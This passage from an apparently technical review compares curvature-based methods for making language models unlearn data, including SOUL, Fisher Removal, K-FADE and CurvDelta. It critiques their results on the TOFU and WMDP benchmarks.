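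The retain set also has to represent whatever behaviour should survive. A direction that never matters on the retain set has no curvature in $G$, so the formula doesn't penalize movement along it. Add a third weight to the first example, with a curvature of 0.0001 and the same forget gradient of 1. Under the same budget, the preconditioned step moves this weight by about 100 and the other two by 0.01 or less. This is ideal if the weight matters only for the forget set. But if it also carries harmless virology knowledge that the retain set doesn't include, the update can destroy that knowledge without the damage showing up on the retain set.

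Damping limits such moves by penalizing distance in every direction. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the third weight's gradient is multiplied by 99 instead of 10,000. Too much damping cancels the benefit of curvature, because $G + \lambda I$ is then nearly the same in all directions. In the original two-weight example, $\lambda = 100$ cuts the gain from 1.005 to 0.29, not far above the first-order gain of 0.199. The right value depends on the model and the retain set, so it has to be tuned.

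Finally, the estimate of $G$ has to be good, but for a model with billions of weights it can only be approximate. The diagonal, K-FAC and EK-FAC estimates discard different amounts of detail. Hong and colleagues' experiment suggests that this detail matters, but they were predicting retraining in tiny networks, not limiting damage in language models.

### Predictions

Taken together, the arguments make several predictions that experiments on language models can check.

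1. Better estimates of $G$ should forget more at equal damage. The comparison has to hold the retain-set KL divergence fixed, or plot forgetting against it, because a method can always forget more by taking a larger step. Estimates that include interactions between weights should beat diagonal ones, unless the interactions happen not to matter for the forget gradient.

2. $G$ should be fitted on the retain set only. Including forget examples charges the update for changing the very outputs it is meant to change. The averaging example points the same way, since the retain set's Hessian gave the exact answer and the full Hessian fell short. The harm may be modest, because extra curvature exactly along $g$ shortens the step without turning it.

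3. One step may be enough when the required change is small. This is more likely on TOFU, where the model picked up the facts in a short final round of fine-tuning, than on WMDP, and McKinney and colleagues did use a single step on the one and eight on the other. The least-change argument gives no stopping point, though.

4. Neither argument promises resistance to relearning. A model that had never seen the forget set would have to learn it from scratch, but a local step from the original weights comes with no such assurance. The least-change argument may even give some reason to worry. It favours directions that hardly affect the retain set, and $\tfrac12\delta^\top G\delta$ is the same for $-\delta$ as for $\delta$, so reversing the update is as cheap as making it. Later training on ordinary text would have little reason to oppose the reversal.

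## Curvature estimated one parameter at a time

The smallest curvature estimate keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, one number per weight. By the least-change argument, it should help less than an estimate that includes interactions, but it takes no more memory than the running averages AdamW already stores. SOUL, which Jia and colleagues published in 2024, uses such an estimate and opened the question of whether the optimizer matters in language-model unlearning. On TOFU, switching from AdamW to SOUL cut a model's accuracy on the authors it was supposed to forget from 73% to 10%. The drop is large, but there are good reasons to doubt that the switch brought the model closer to a retrained one, and even better reasons to doubt that curvature caused the drop.

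### From one influence step to many

SOUL replaces the single update of the retraining argument with many small steps. Jia and colleagues noticed that this update has the same form as one step of Newton's method. Newton's method repeats the step, recomputing the gradient and the Hessian each time.

They needed an optimizer cheap enough for a model with seven billion weights, and they chose Sophia. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sophia*, had designed it for pretraining, where it reached the same loss as Adam in half as many steps on models of up to 1.5 billion weights. Its update is

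$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \; \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{m_t}{\max\{\gamma h_t,\, \epsilon\}},\; 1\right)$$

where $m_t$ is a running average of the gradient, $h_t$ is a running average of the estimated diagonal curvature, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$ are constants. Every operation applies to each weight separately. The clip function keeps the fraction between $-1$ and 1, so no weight can move by more than $\eta$ in one step.

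The loss $\tfrac12(100a^2 + b^2)$ from the first section shows why Sophia divides each slope by its curvature. At $a = 0.01$ and $b = 1$, both slopes equal 1. AdamW moves every weight roughly equally far, so the step of 1 needed to bring $b$ to its best value, 0, would also move $a$ from 0.01 to $-0.99$. Sophia with $\gamma = 1$ and $\eta = 1$ divides the slopes by the curvatures, 100 and 1, so it moves $a$ by 0.01 and $b$ by 1, and both reach 0.

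Clipping guards against bad curvature estimates. If $h_t$ is negative or close to zero, a plain Newton step would go the wrong way or be enormous. Sophia divides by $\epsilon$ instead, so the result hits the limit and the weight moves by exactly $\eta$ against the sign of its gradient. Liu and colleagues call this a backup, and they advise choosing $\gamma$ by watching the fraction of weights that hit the limit, because if nearly all of them do, the curvature no longer affects the update.

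SOUL applies this update as descent on retain data, as above, and as ascent on forget data, with a plus sign in place of the minus. Raising a loss is the same as lowering its negative, so the ascent update amounts to applying Sophia to the forget term of GradDiff. Losses that already fall as the model forgets, such as NPO, need only descent. In practice, then, SOUL keeps the unlearning loss unchanged and replaces AdamW with Sophia. Comparing the two optimizers could isolate the effect of curvature, provided nothing else changes.

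### The TOFU experiment

Jia and colleagues used the 10% split of TOFU and a LLaMA2-7B-chat model fine-tuned on the full dataset. They tried each optimizer with the GradDiff, NPO and preference optimization (PO) losses. PO trains the model to answer forget-set questions with refusals such as "I'm not sure." For each combination of optimizer and loss, they chose the learning rate and $\lambda$, the weight on the retain loss, by grid search.

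They counted an answer as correct if its sentence embedding, a numerical summary of its meaning, was closer to the right answer than to any of TOFU's false ones. ROUGE-L measures how much of the right answer's wording the output reproduces.

| Loss | Optimizer | Learning rate | $\lambda$ | Forget accuracy | Forget ROUGE-L | Retain accuracy | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
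| None (original model) | – | – | – | 85.25% | 0.98 | 85.75% | 89.00% | 86.32% |
| GradDiff | AdamW | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.3 | 72.75% | 0.52 | 76.50% | 71.00% | 79.49% |
| GradDiff | Sophia | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 10.25% | 0.02 | 72.25% | 78.00% | 82.05% |
| PO | AdamW | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 37.00% | 0.09 | 82.75% | 90.00% | 84.62% |
| PO | Sophia | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 28.75% | 0.08 | 82.75% | 90.00% | 86.32% |
| NPO | AdamW | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 16.00% | 0.05 | 80.75% | 85.00% | 82.91% |
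| NPO | Sophia | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 16.00% | 0.03 | 81.25% | 89.00% | 85.47% |

The better a loss already worked with AdamW, the less Sophia improved forgetting. Compared with AdamW, Sophia with GradDiff lowered forget accuracy by 62.5 percentage points, lowered accuracy on the retained authors by about four points, and raised accuracy on real authors by seven. With PO, Sophia lowered forget accuracy by about eight points more than AdamW did, and with NPO it did not lower it any further.

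Part of this pattern comes from the measure. TOFU supplies five false answers per question, so an output unrelated to the question should be closest to the right answer about one time in six (17%). NPO with AdamW was already at that level, so Sophia had no room to improve on it. Sophia did score slightly higher on utility, with four more correct answers out of 100 about real authors and three more out of 117 about the world. Jia and colleagues give no error bars, and differences this small could easily be noise.

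The GradDiff result has a different problem. The AdamW run hardly forgot anything, with a forget-set ROUGE of 0.52 in the table, but GradDiff can forget much more with a first-order optimizer. Dorna and colleagues found that it erased far more than retraining would, and McKinney and colleagues used it to bring ROUGE down to 0.07 on the same split. So the biggest gain in the study comes from the comparison with the weakest baseline.

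Jia and colleagues also tested the one-shot influence update that SOUL was meant to improve on. It had almost no effect, lowering forget accuracy from 85.25% to 84.25% and ROUGE from 0.98 to 0.96. They blame the method's static nature. But the step may have been too short, so the result doesn't show whether its direction was right. A longer step in the same direction would have been a useful control, particularly as McKinney and colleagues later got good results on TOFU from a single step with a better curvature estimate.

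### Copyrighted text and toxic answers

In another experiment, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the Harry Potter books and then had them forget 200 passages. They scored forgetting with BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original text, on continuations of 300-token prompts. On LLaMA2-7B, where the original model scored 3.50, Sophia improved on AdamW with every loss:

- from 0.63 to 0.42 with GradDiff
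- from 0.85 to 0.53 with PO
- from 0.40 to 0.18 with NPO

Here NPO, the strongest loss, appears to benefit most, with a drop of more than half. The smaller gain for the strongest loss on TOFU is therefore not a general rule.

The comparison is also cleaner for GradDiff and NPO on LLaMA2-7B, because the AdamW and Sophia runs used the same learning rate, $\lambda$ and number of epochs. The models trained with Sophia still forgot more, and their perplexity on Wikipedia text was lower (10.66 against 11.18 for GradDiff, 9.37 against 10.17 for NPO). The other utility scores are less favorable to Sophia. Jia and colleagues report an improvement in zero-shot accuracy, averaged over eight standard question sets, but only the smaller model, OPT-1.3B, improved. On LLaMA2-7B, accuracy was slightly lower with Sophia for all three losses, by as much as a point for PO.

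Sophia did not always do better under matched settings, either. When the task was to stop LLaMA2-7B from giving toxic answers, GradDiff with identical settings produced nearly the same toxicity scores under both optimizers, and neither run changed the original model much. PO did improve with Sophia on this task, but with a $\lambda$ ten times smaller.

### Against a retrained model

In SOUL, GradDiff's forget quality rises from 0.02 with AdamW to 1.00 with Sophia, but SOUL and TOFU define forget quality differently. TOFU uses the p-value from a comparison with a retrained model. Jia and colleagues compared the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with its truth ratios on the retain set, and reported 1 minus the p-value. A high score in SOUL therefore means that the model's truth ratios differ between the two sets.

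A retrained model would also treat them differently, so the measure does detect a change. But it can't detect overshooting, because the score reaches 1.00 once the two distributions are clearly apart and stays there however much further the model goes.

McKinney and colleagues ran SOUL with GradDiff at its default settings and scored it the standard way. Forget quality, which is a p-value, was $5.56 \times 10^{-14}$. With 400 questions, that corresponds to a largest gap of about 0.28 between the cumulative distributions for the unlearned and retrained models. Maini and colleagues reported about $2 \times 10^{-19}$ for a model before any unlearning, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.33. On this measure, the model trained with SOUL was still nearly as far from the retrained model as one that had undergone no unlearning.

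SOUL had apparently overshot the target, with a ROUGE of 0.02 on the forget set, whereas the retrained model scored 0.41. A model not trained on an author still writes a plausible answer that shares many words with the true one. When McKinney and colleagues asked a retrained model for the name of a geology author born in Karachi, it invented one, "Raza Ali". The SOUL model answered questions about its forgotten author in Cyrillic characters. Jia and colleagues' own examples are similar. After GradDiff with Sophia, the model answered with a row of opening braces, and after NPO with Sophia it gave what looks like the end of the Serbian word for "chronology". The damage also affected answers about retained authors. When asked about one from Baku, the GradDiff model began a correct sentence but switched to braces halfway through "Azerbaijan".

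Their membership inference test supports the same conclusion. A score of 0.5 means that an attacker does no better than guessing. Jia and colleagues treated lower as better and reported a fall from 0.79 to 0.22 for GradDiff with Sophia. But a score well below 0.5 means that the forgotten text scored as less familiar than the text used as an example of unseen data. An attacker could exploit that just as well by reversing the guess. A retrained model might not score exactly 0.5 either, because the comparison text was about real authors and world facts, which differ from TOFU's biographies in other ways, but its score is unlikely to be close to 0.22.

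None of this matters much if the goal is output suppression, and for that goal the rescored results are partly favorable to SOUL. Its model utility was 0.58, close to the retrained model's 0.61, while first-order GradDiff had a utility of 0.07 in the same table. The comparison favors SOUL less than these numbers suggest, because McKinney and colleagues reported the run with the largest product of forget quality and utility for the first-order baselines. Forget quality varies over many powers of ten and utility doesn't, so this rule will select a badly damaged model if its p-value is slightly better. A gentler GradDiff run could have had much higher utility. SOUL also did more damage than its utility score suggests, since its ROUGE on retained authors was 0.45, compared with 0.98 for the retrained model.

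The rescoring may also understate how well SOUL can perform. SOUL's default settings came from a search guided by measures that never penalize overshooting. Forget quality usually rises and then falls during training, so an earlier checkpoint or a smaller learning rate might have scored far better. McKinney and colleagues showed that SOUL as published does not imitate retraining on TOFU, but their result doesn't rule out that Sophia could with different settings.

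The only evidence on hazardous knowledge is in a footnote by McKinney and colleagues, who tried to replicate SOUL on WMDP. They found that, at a given level of accuracy on the biology questions, SOUL lowered MMLU scores significantly more than their other baselines did. They call the runs preliminary and give no numbers. The other baselines, RMU and ELM, also use different losses, so the result counts against SOUL as a complete method but doesn't show how Sophia compares with AdamW.

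### Did curvature cause the gain?

Even if SOUL's extra forgetting is useful for some purpose, it is unclear whether second-order information produced it. The best clue is Jia and colleagues' explanation that SOUL takes hardly any longer to run than AdamW because it approximates the diagonal of the Hessian by squaring each entry of the gradient. They put this explanation in an appendix of the preprint and moved it to the main text of the final conference version, without changing the TOFU results.

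AdamW keeps a running average of the same quantity. Leaving aside weight decay and small corrections, the two updates for a single weight are

$$\text{AdamW: } \; \eta\, \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon'} \qquad\qquad \text{SOUL: } \; \eta\; \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{m_t}{\max\{\gamma h_t,\, \epsilon\}},\, 1\right)$$

where $v_t$ and $h_t$ are both running averages of the squared gradient. SOUL therefore has no information about the loss that AdamW lacks. The differences are the missing square root, the clipping, the constants, and whatever the grid search chose.

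#### Squared gradients and real curvature

A squared gradient can be a valid estimate of curvature, depending on which answers the gradient is computed for. Liu and colleagues sample answers from the model's own predictions and square the gradient for those answers. On average, this gives the diagonal of the Gauss-Newton matrix. Squaring the ordinary training gradient, which uses the answers in the dataset, gives the diagonal of the empirical Fisher matrix, which can be quite different.

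Suppose a model chooses between two answers and has one weight, which sets the log-odds of the recorded answer. Let $p$ be that answer's probability. The true curvature is $p(1-p)$. With sampled answers, the average squared gradient is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2$, which simplifies to the true curvature. With the recorded answer, the squared gradient is $(1-p)^2$, which matches the true curvature at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.99, when the model has memorized the answer, the true curvature is 0.0099 and the squared gradient is 0.0001, which is 99 times too small. At $p = 0.01$, after the model has forgotten the answer, the squared gradient is 0.98, which is 99 times too large.

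This error may be tolerable in ordinary training, because the model's predictions gradually come to match the data. Unlearning starts from memorized answers and drives their probability towards zero, so the error is a problem both at the start, when that probability is high, and at the end, when it is close to zero.

SOUL probably squared the training gradient, although Jia and colleagues also refer to Sophia's Gauss-Newton estimate, which uses sampled answers. They updated $h_t$ at every step, whereas Liu and colleagues updated it every ten steps to save time. Sampling answers would have required a second gradient at each step and should have made SOUL noticeably slower, but it didn't.

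The least-change argument requires curvature estimated on the retain set alone, but SOUL's algorithm keeps one running average for the whole unlearning loss. Large gradients on the forget set would therefore shrink the steps that are meant to cause forgetting.

#### When the curvature term acts

The constants raise a more basic doubt about how often the curvature estimate affects the update. Liu and colleagues suggest an $\epsilon$ of around $10^{-12}$, just enough to avoid dividing by zero. Jia and colleagues set $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and $\gamma = 0.04$. With these values, the denominator $\max\{0.04\,h_t,\, 10^{-5}\}$ depends on $h_t$ only when $h_t$ is above 0.00025, which typically means a gradient larger than about 0.016 for that single weight.

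Very few weights can have gradients that large, because the squared length of the full gradient is the sum of its squared entries. If the length is 10, at most 400,000 of the model's seven billion weights can be over the threshold, or fewer than one in 10,000. Even at a length of 100, more than 99% would be under it. For every weight under the threshold, the denominator is a constant, so the update is a first-order step. The weight moves by the full $\eta$ if its average gradient exceeds $10^{-5}$, and proportionally less if its average gradient is smaller.

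Most of the few weights above the threshold also hit the clipping limit. If a weight's gradient stays at $g$, the fraction is $1/(0.04\,g)$, which exceeds the limit of 1 until $g$ reaches 25. So if the code follows the published formula and constants, SOUL's curvature estimate had almost no effect on the updates.

Sophia must then have forgotten more than AdamW for some other reason, plausibly step length. Suppose the gradient for some weight is pure noise with a typical size of 0.001. Averaging reduces it to about 0.00023. AdamW divides this by 0.001 and moves the weight by about $0.23\eta$. SOUL divides by $10^{-5}$, gets 23, clips it to 1 and moves the weight by the full $\eta$, more than four times as far. Jia and colleagues used one example per batch, which makes gradients noisy. Two runs with the same learning rate, such as the copyright runs with matched settings, could therefore have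 moved the weights by quite different distances.

Jia and colleagues did search over learning rates, and a good search would have found a larger one for AdamW if it helped, but they report neither the range they searched nor how they picked the winner. On TOFU, the search also ended at different values of $\lambda$, the weight on the retain loss, for the two optimizers. GradDiff used 0.3 with AdamW and 2 with Sophia, which could by itself explain Sophia's better scores on real authors and world facts.

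Experience from pretraining suggests that settings don't carry over from one optimizer to the other. *No Train No Gain* (2023) describes replacing the usual optimizer with Sophia in existing training pipelines. With BERT, the loss sometimes became undefined during the search for good settings, and with T5, training diverged at higher learning rates or gave poor results until the researchers made further adjustments. Lion, a first-order optimizer they also tested, had the same problems with both models.

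The obvious control would be to run SOUL with $h_t$ fixed at zero and everything else unchanged, including the clipping and $\epsilon$. If the results stayed the same, curvature would have played no part in them. Without that run, SOUL is evidence that the choice and tuning of the optimizer matter a lot for GradDiff, but only weak evidence that curvature helps.

### Blocks of 48 weights

Also in 2024, Gu, Sultana and colleagues, in *Second-Order Information Matters*, compared gradient ascent with two methods that use a slightly richer curvature estimate than SOUL's. They divided the weights into groups of 48 and kept the interactions within each group. The estimate therefore includes each weight's interactions with 47 others, where a diagonal estimate includes none. In a model with 125 million weights, that is still much closer to a diagonal than to the full matrix.

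They built the inverse directly. Starting from the identity matrix, they added in 1,024 gradients from the retain set, one at a time, with the formula

$$(A + uv^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}u\,v^\top A^{-1}}{1 + v^\top A^{-1}u}$$

which updates a known inverse when the matrix changes by the product of two vectors. This is again an empirical Fisher matrix, but unlike SOUL's it comes from retain data only. One of their methods, Fisher Removal, multiplies the forget gradient by the resulting inverse and takes an ascent step. The other, Fisher Forgetting, adds random noise to the weights, with more noise where the retain set's curvature is low. It doesn't use the forget gradient at all.

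Gu and colleagues tested GPT-Neo and OPT models with 125 million to 2.7 billion weights, fine-tuned on four question-answering and word-prediction datasets. They removed 128 examples, or 256 in two rounds, and measured exposure, which compares the probability the model assigns to a forgotten text with the probabilities it assigns to 1,000 other passages. They did not test on TOFU or WMDP.

Fisher Removal reduced exposure the most. Its average rank among five methods, including retraining, was 1.3 on GPT-Neo, against 2.3 for gradient ascent. For preserving accuracy, the two had almost the same average rank, 4.1 and 4.2, but individual results varied widely. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, OPT-2.7B's accuracy fell by about 62 percentage points after one round of gradient ascent and by under 3 after one round of Fisher Removal. After two rounds of either method, it had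 fallen by more than 60.

As was done with SOUL, Gu and colleagues counted more forgetting as better, even beyond the point that retraining reaches. On the PIQA dataset with the smallest GPT-Neo model, retraining lowered exposure by 0.03 and Fisher Removal lowered it by 1.95. They consider Fisher Removal's result stronger, but it is an overshoot if the goal is to approximate retraining.

Fisher Removal also did best, short of retraining, in a test of memorized text. A GPT-Neo model trained on medical records could reproduce 16 of 128 sampled passages. Gradient ascent reduced that to 8, Fisher Removal to 4 and retraining to 0. Fisher Forgetting also reached 8, and it matched or beat gradient ascent in all four versions of the test. It only adds noise and uses no information about which texts to forget, so much of the drop may come from disturbing the weights in almost any way.

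The tuning was uneven here too, and more openly so. Gu and colleagues picked the settings of the second-order methods by grid search but left gradient ascent at a fixed rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. Fisher Removal's rate was $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$, five times as high. Fisher Removal's matrix starts as the identity, so its inverse stays close to the identity unless the squared gradients within a group sum to something comparable with 1. If they don't, Fisher Removal is roughly gradient ascent with a step five times as large. Step size can't fully explain the difference between the methods, since gradient ascent often did more damage at its lower rate, but the uneven tuning makes the effect of curvature hard to separate from the effect of step size.

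Searching over rates for gradient ascent would have taken very little time. In the medical-records test, one run of gradient ascent took 4 seconds and one run of Fisher Removal took 1,570 seconds, long enough to try gradient ascent at nearly 400 different settings.

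## Curvature that accounts for interactions between parameters

Blocks of 48 weights leave out nearly all the interactions in a language model. One large weight matrix in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 × 11,008 entries, or about 45 million weights, and their exact curvature matrix would have about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) represents the curvature matrix with about 138 million numbers and still covers the interaction between every pair of weights. James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced K-FAC in 2015 to speed up ordinary training, and two groups applied it to unlearning in 2026. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that curvature helps, but it improves what the model keeps more consistently than it brings the model's forgetting closer to retraining.

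### How K-FAC and EK-FAC work

A weight matrix $W$ turns inputs $a$ into outputs $s = Wa$. If $q$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs, the gradient for the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$ is $a_j q_i$. The curvature entry for a pair of weights is the average product of their gradients, so it involves two inputs and two output gradients.

K-FAC simplifies this with two assumptions. It treats weights in different matrices as if they did not interact, which leaves one block of curvature per weight matrix. Within a block, it treats the inputs as statistically independent of the output gradients, so the average of their product becomes a product of averages:

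$$G_W = \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes qq^\top\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[aa^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[qq^\top] = A \otimes S$$

The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. $A$ records which inputs tend to be large together, and $S$ records the same for the output gradients. McKinney and colleagues compute the gradients for tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, which gives the Gauss-Newton matrix. SOUL probably squared the gradients for the recorded answers instead, which introduces an error that sampling avoids.

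The factored form takes less computation to invert, because $(A \otimes S)^{-1} = A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$. For the Llama matrix, K-FAC inverts one matrix with 4,096 rows and one with 11,008 instead of one with 45 million. If $V$ is the gradient arranged in the shape of $W$, the preconditioned gradient is $S^{-1} V A^{-1}$.

The first section described a model whose output depends only on the sum of two weights, where a diagonal estimate penalizes changes that leave the sum the same. A network has this dependence when two inputs always have the same value. All four entries of $A$ are then equal, so K-FAC recovers the interaction that the diagonal estimate drops.

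But the independence assumption is often wrong. Suppose a weight's input and output gradient are both 2 on half the texts and both 0 on the rest. Its true curvature is the average of 16 and 0, which is 8. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input, 2, by the average squared output gradient, 2, and gets 4. If the output gradient is instead 0 where the input is 2, and 2 where the input is 0, the true curvature is 0, but K-FAC still gets 4.

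EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) reduces this error. The eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$ combine into a full set of perpendicular directions for the weight matrix. K-FAC estimates the curvature along each direction as an eigenvalue of $A$ times an eigenvalue of $S$. EK-FAC keeps the directions but replaces these products with the average squared gradient along each direction, which it measures in another pass over the data. In the example, it would get 8 and 0. EK-FAC stores one more number per weight. Damping is easy here too, because each direction has its own curvature value.

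### K-FADE step by step

McKinney and colleagues call their method K-FADE (K-FAC for Distribution Erasure). It has no retain loss and keeps no running averages of the gradient. It splits the forget set into as many equal parts as there are steps, and each step works as follows:

1. Fit $A$ and $S$ on the retain set, using the model's current weights.
2. Compute $g$, the average gradient of the forget loss over one part of the forget set.
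3. Precondition the gradient: $r = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} g$.
4. Add $\alpha\, r / \sqrt{g^\top r}$ to the weights, where $\alpha$ is the step size.

Without damping, the predicted KL divergence on the retain set is $\alpha^2/2$ for every step, however large the gradient is. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the predicted divergence is 0.00005. McKinney and colleagues found that this scaling kept a series of steps stable at one fixed $\alpha$.

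K-FADE also makes two choices unrelated to curvature. It changes only the matrices that expand and shrink the hidden state in the model's feed-forward layers, which hold 52% of the weights in Mistral-7B. Its forget loss is the ordinary training loss, $-\log p$, on TOFU, but a margin loss, $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, on WMDP. The two losses differ most for tokens the model is sure of. At $p = 0.99$, raising the token's raw score changes the ordinary loss at a rate of 0.01 and the margin loss at a rate of 1, so the margin loss gives memorized tokens a large gradient from the first step. To isolate the effect of curvature, a first-order baseline would need to use the same loss and change the same matrices.

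### One step on TOFU

On TOFU, McKinney and colleagues took a single K-FAC step on Llama-2-7B, trying step sizes from 0.0025 to 0.011. For each method, the table shows the run with the largest product of forget quality and utility.

| Split | Method | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE, retained authors | ROUGE, forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
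| 5% | GradDiff | 0.0118 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 5% | SimNPO | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 5% | K-FADE | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 10% | Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| 10% | GradDiff | 3.34 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 10% | SimNPO | 0.0208 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 10% | K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

On the 10% split, K-FADE was the only method to pass the usual p-value threshold of 0.05, and it kept more utility than SimNPO. The p-values exaggerate K-FADE's lead. They correspond to maximum gaps of about 0.04 for K-FADE and 0.11 for SimNPO from the retrained model's truth ratios. On the 5% split, the gaps are about 0.06 and 0.075, a difference of three questions out of 200.

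Tuning may also explain part of the lead. SimNPO ran at its published default settings, while K-FADE's result is the best of a sweep, chosen with a score that requires the retrained model. The comparison also omits NPO, which Choi and colleagues, using AdamW and a smaller Llama model, brought close to the retrained model's overall score on the same split. These results show that one well-chosen step can imitate retraining on TOFU's main test, but they don't rule out that a well-tuned first-order method could do the same.

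K-FADE's scores on the retained authors are less impressive than its overall utility. On the 10% split, its ROUGE on these authors was 0.52, compared with 0.98 for the retrained model. SimNPO scored lower, at 0.44, but K-FADE had fitted its curvature on these authors, so it should have protected their answers best. A single large step probably goes beyond the region where the quadratic approximation holds.

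Answers about the forgotten authors also became less fluent. McKinney and colleagues asked each model about Hina Ameen, the geology author from Karachi. When asked for the author's name, the K-FADE model invented one, "Adeel Ahmed", much as the retrained model had. When asked what Hina Ameen writes, it repeated "Hina" over and over, while SimNPO's model and the retrained model gave wrong but fluent answers. Forget quality misses this kind of failure because it compares the probabilities of fixed answers and does not use the text the model generates.

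### Eight steps on hazardous knowledge

For WMDP, McKinney and colleagues used K-FADE with EK-FAC for eight steps on Zephyr-7B, a chat model based on Mistral-7B. They changed only layers 3 to 6. Four steps targeted biology, with 4,000 Wikipedia passages as the retain set. The other four targeted cybersecurity, with 4,000 harmless cybersecurity passages added to the retain set.

They compared it with published models unlearned by RMU and by ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which trains a model to produce harmless, coherent text in place of the forgotten material. MT-Bench measures answer quality, which GPT-4 scores out of 10. The last column gives a new measure of specificity, the average KL divergence per token from the original model, over the original model's answers to 30,000 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

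| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench | KL on Alpaca (× 10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.2 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 6.7 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 5.3 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 2.9 |

All three methods suppressed the hazardous answers equally well, within the margin of error, so the damage they caused can be compared fairly. K-FADE and RMU differed little on MMLU, but K-FADE's KL divergence was a little over half of RMU's, and the 95% confidence intervals (2.4 to 3.5 and 4.4 to 6.1) don't overlap. K-FADE had never used Alpaca data, so the protection carried over from Wikipedia text to a quite different kind of writing.

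The lower average comes from typical answers, not the worst ones. K-FADE and RMU both left most answers almost unchanged and ruined a small group, while ELM changed nearly all of them to some degree. When asked how a virus enters a host cell, which is ordinary school biology, the K-FADE model produced a string of "Ant" and closing brackets. McKinney and colleagues found K-FADE's damage concentrated in cell biology, virology and genetics, and they attribute it to the virology papers in the forget set. The least-change argument predicts such damage if the retain set contains little harmless biology, which is probably true of 4,000 passages of general Wikipedia text. ELM's worst failures were in programming, where its model could no longer explain simple C programs.

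The comparison has no GA, GradDiff or NPO run, so the baselines differ from K-FADE in their losses as well as in their use of curvature. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap with first-order runs on the same model and the cybersecurity questions. GradDiff lowered accuracy to 24.2%, but MMLU fell from 58.5% to 47.7%. NPO lowered accuracy only to 34.6%, with MMLU at 54.2%. Both look clearly worse than K-FADE, which also suppressed biology and lost about one point of MMLU. But the two papers used different set-ups, and the GradDiff and NPO losses are sensitive to tuning, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

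### Does a better estimate forget better?

The most direct test changes only the curvature estimate. McKinney and colleagues ran it on Phi-1.5, a small model they fine-tuned on TOFU, taking a single unlearning step on the 10% split. They tried a diagonal estimate, K-FAC, EK-FAC, and EK-FAC fitted on the forget and retain sets together. For each one, they swept the step size and plotted forget quality against KL divergence on the retain set, so the methods could be compared at equal divergence.

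K-FAC and EK-FAC performed about equally well, and both were much better than the diagonal estimate, which reached high forget quality only after seriously damaging utility and the outputs on the retain set. Including the forget set when fitting the curvature generally made the updates less specific. These findings fit the least-change argument's predictions that interactions between weights matter and that the curvature should come from retain data alone. They also suggest diminishing returns from refining the curvature estimate, since K-FAC's updates were only slightly less specific than EK-FAC's. In Hong and colleagues' tiny networks, EK-FAC had predicted the results of retraining better than K-FAC.

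The diagonal estimate's poor result may partly reflect a bad damping value. It used 10⁻¹⁰, as did EK-FAC, while K-FAC used 10⁻⁸. A diagonal estimate with many tiny entries could need more damping to avoid very large changes to the corresponding weights.

The experiment also included the identity matrix, which reduces the step to plain gradient ascent, but the discussion of the results covers only the curvature estimates. Even a very poor result for the identity matrix would be little evidence against first-order unlearning in general, because a single plain gradient step is a much weaker method than ten epochs of SimNPO with AdamW. The experiment is good evidence that K-FAC is better than a diagonal estimate for one-step unlearning, but it doesn't show whether K-FAC beats a good optimizer with no curvature estimate. Testing that would require runs that share a loss.

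### Restricting where the updates can go

Xiao and colleagues provide such runs with CurvDelta. K-FADE uses curvature to choose each step, whereas CurvDelta uses it once, at the original model, to limit which changes are allowed. An ordinary optimizer then minimizes an ordinary unlearning loss within those limits.

It starts by fitting $A$ and $S$ on the retain set. For each matrix, it finds the leading eigenvectors, just enough of them to account for a chosen share $\gamma$ of the spectrum, and blocks those directions. If $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ are the projections that remove them, the change to a weight matrix is

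$$\Delta W = P_{\text{out}}\, \delta\, P_{\text{in}}$$

and AdamW trains $\delta$. The blocked directions stay blocked however AdamW rescales the gradient. In the earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 1, a $\gamma$ of 0.9 would freeze the first weight and leave the second free. With the same damage budget as before, the forget loss would rise by 1, almost as much as the 1.005 from full preconditioning.

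This table compares CurvDelta with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights without restriction, on TOFU's 10% split. Each row holds the loss fixed.

| Model | Loss | Forget quality, full fine-tuning | Forget quality, CurvDelta | Utility, full fine-tuning | Utility, CurvDelta | Utility, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | NPO | 0.008 | 0.6 | 0.504 | 0.665 | 0.650 |
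| Llama-3.2-3B | SimNPO | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.581 | 0.657 | 0.650 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NPO | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.572 | 0.637 | 0.646 |
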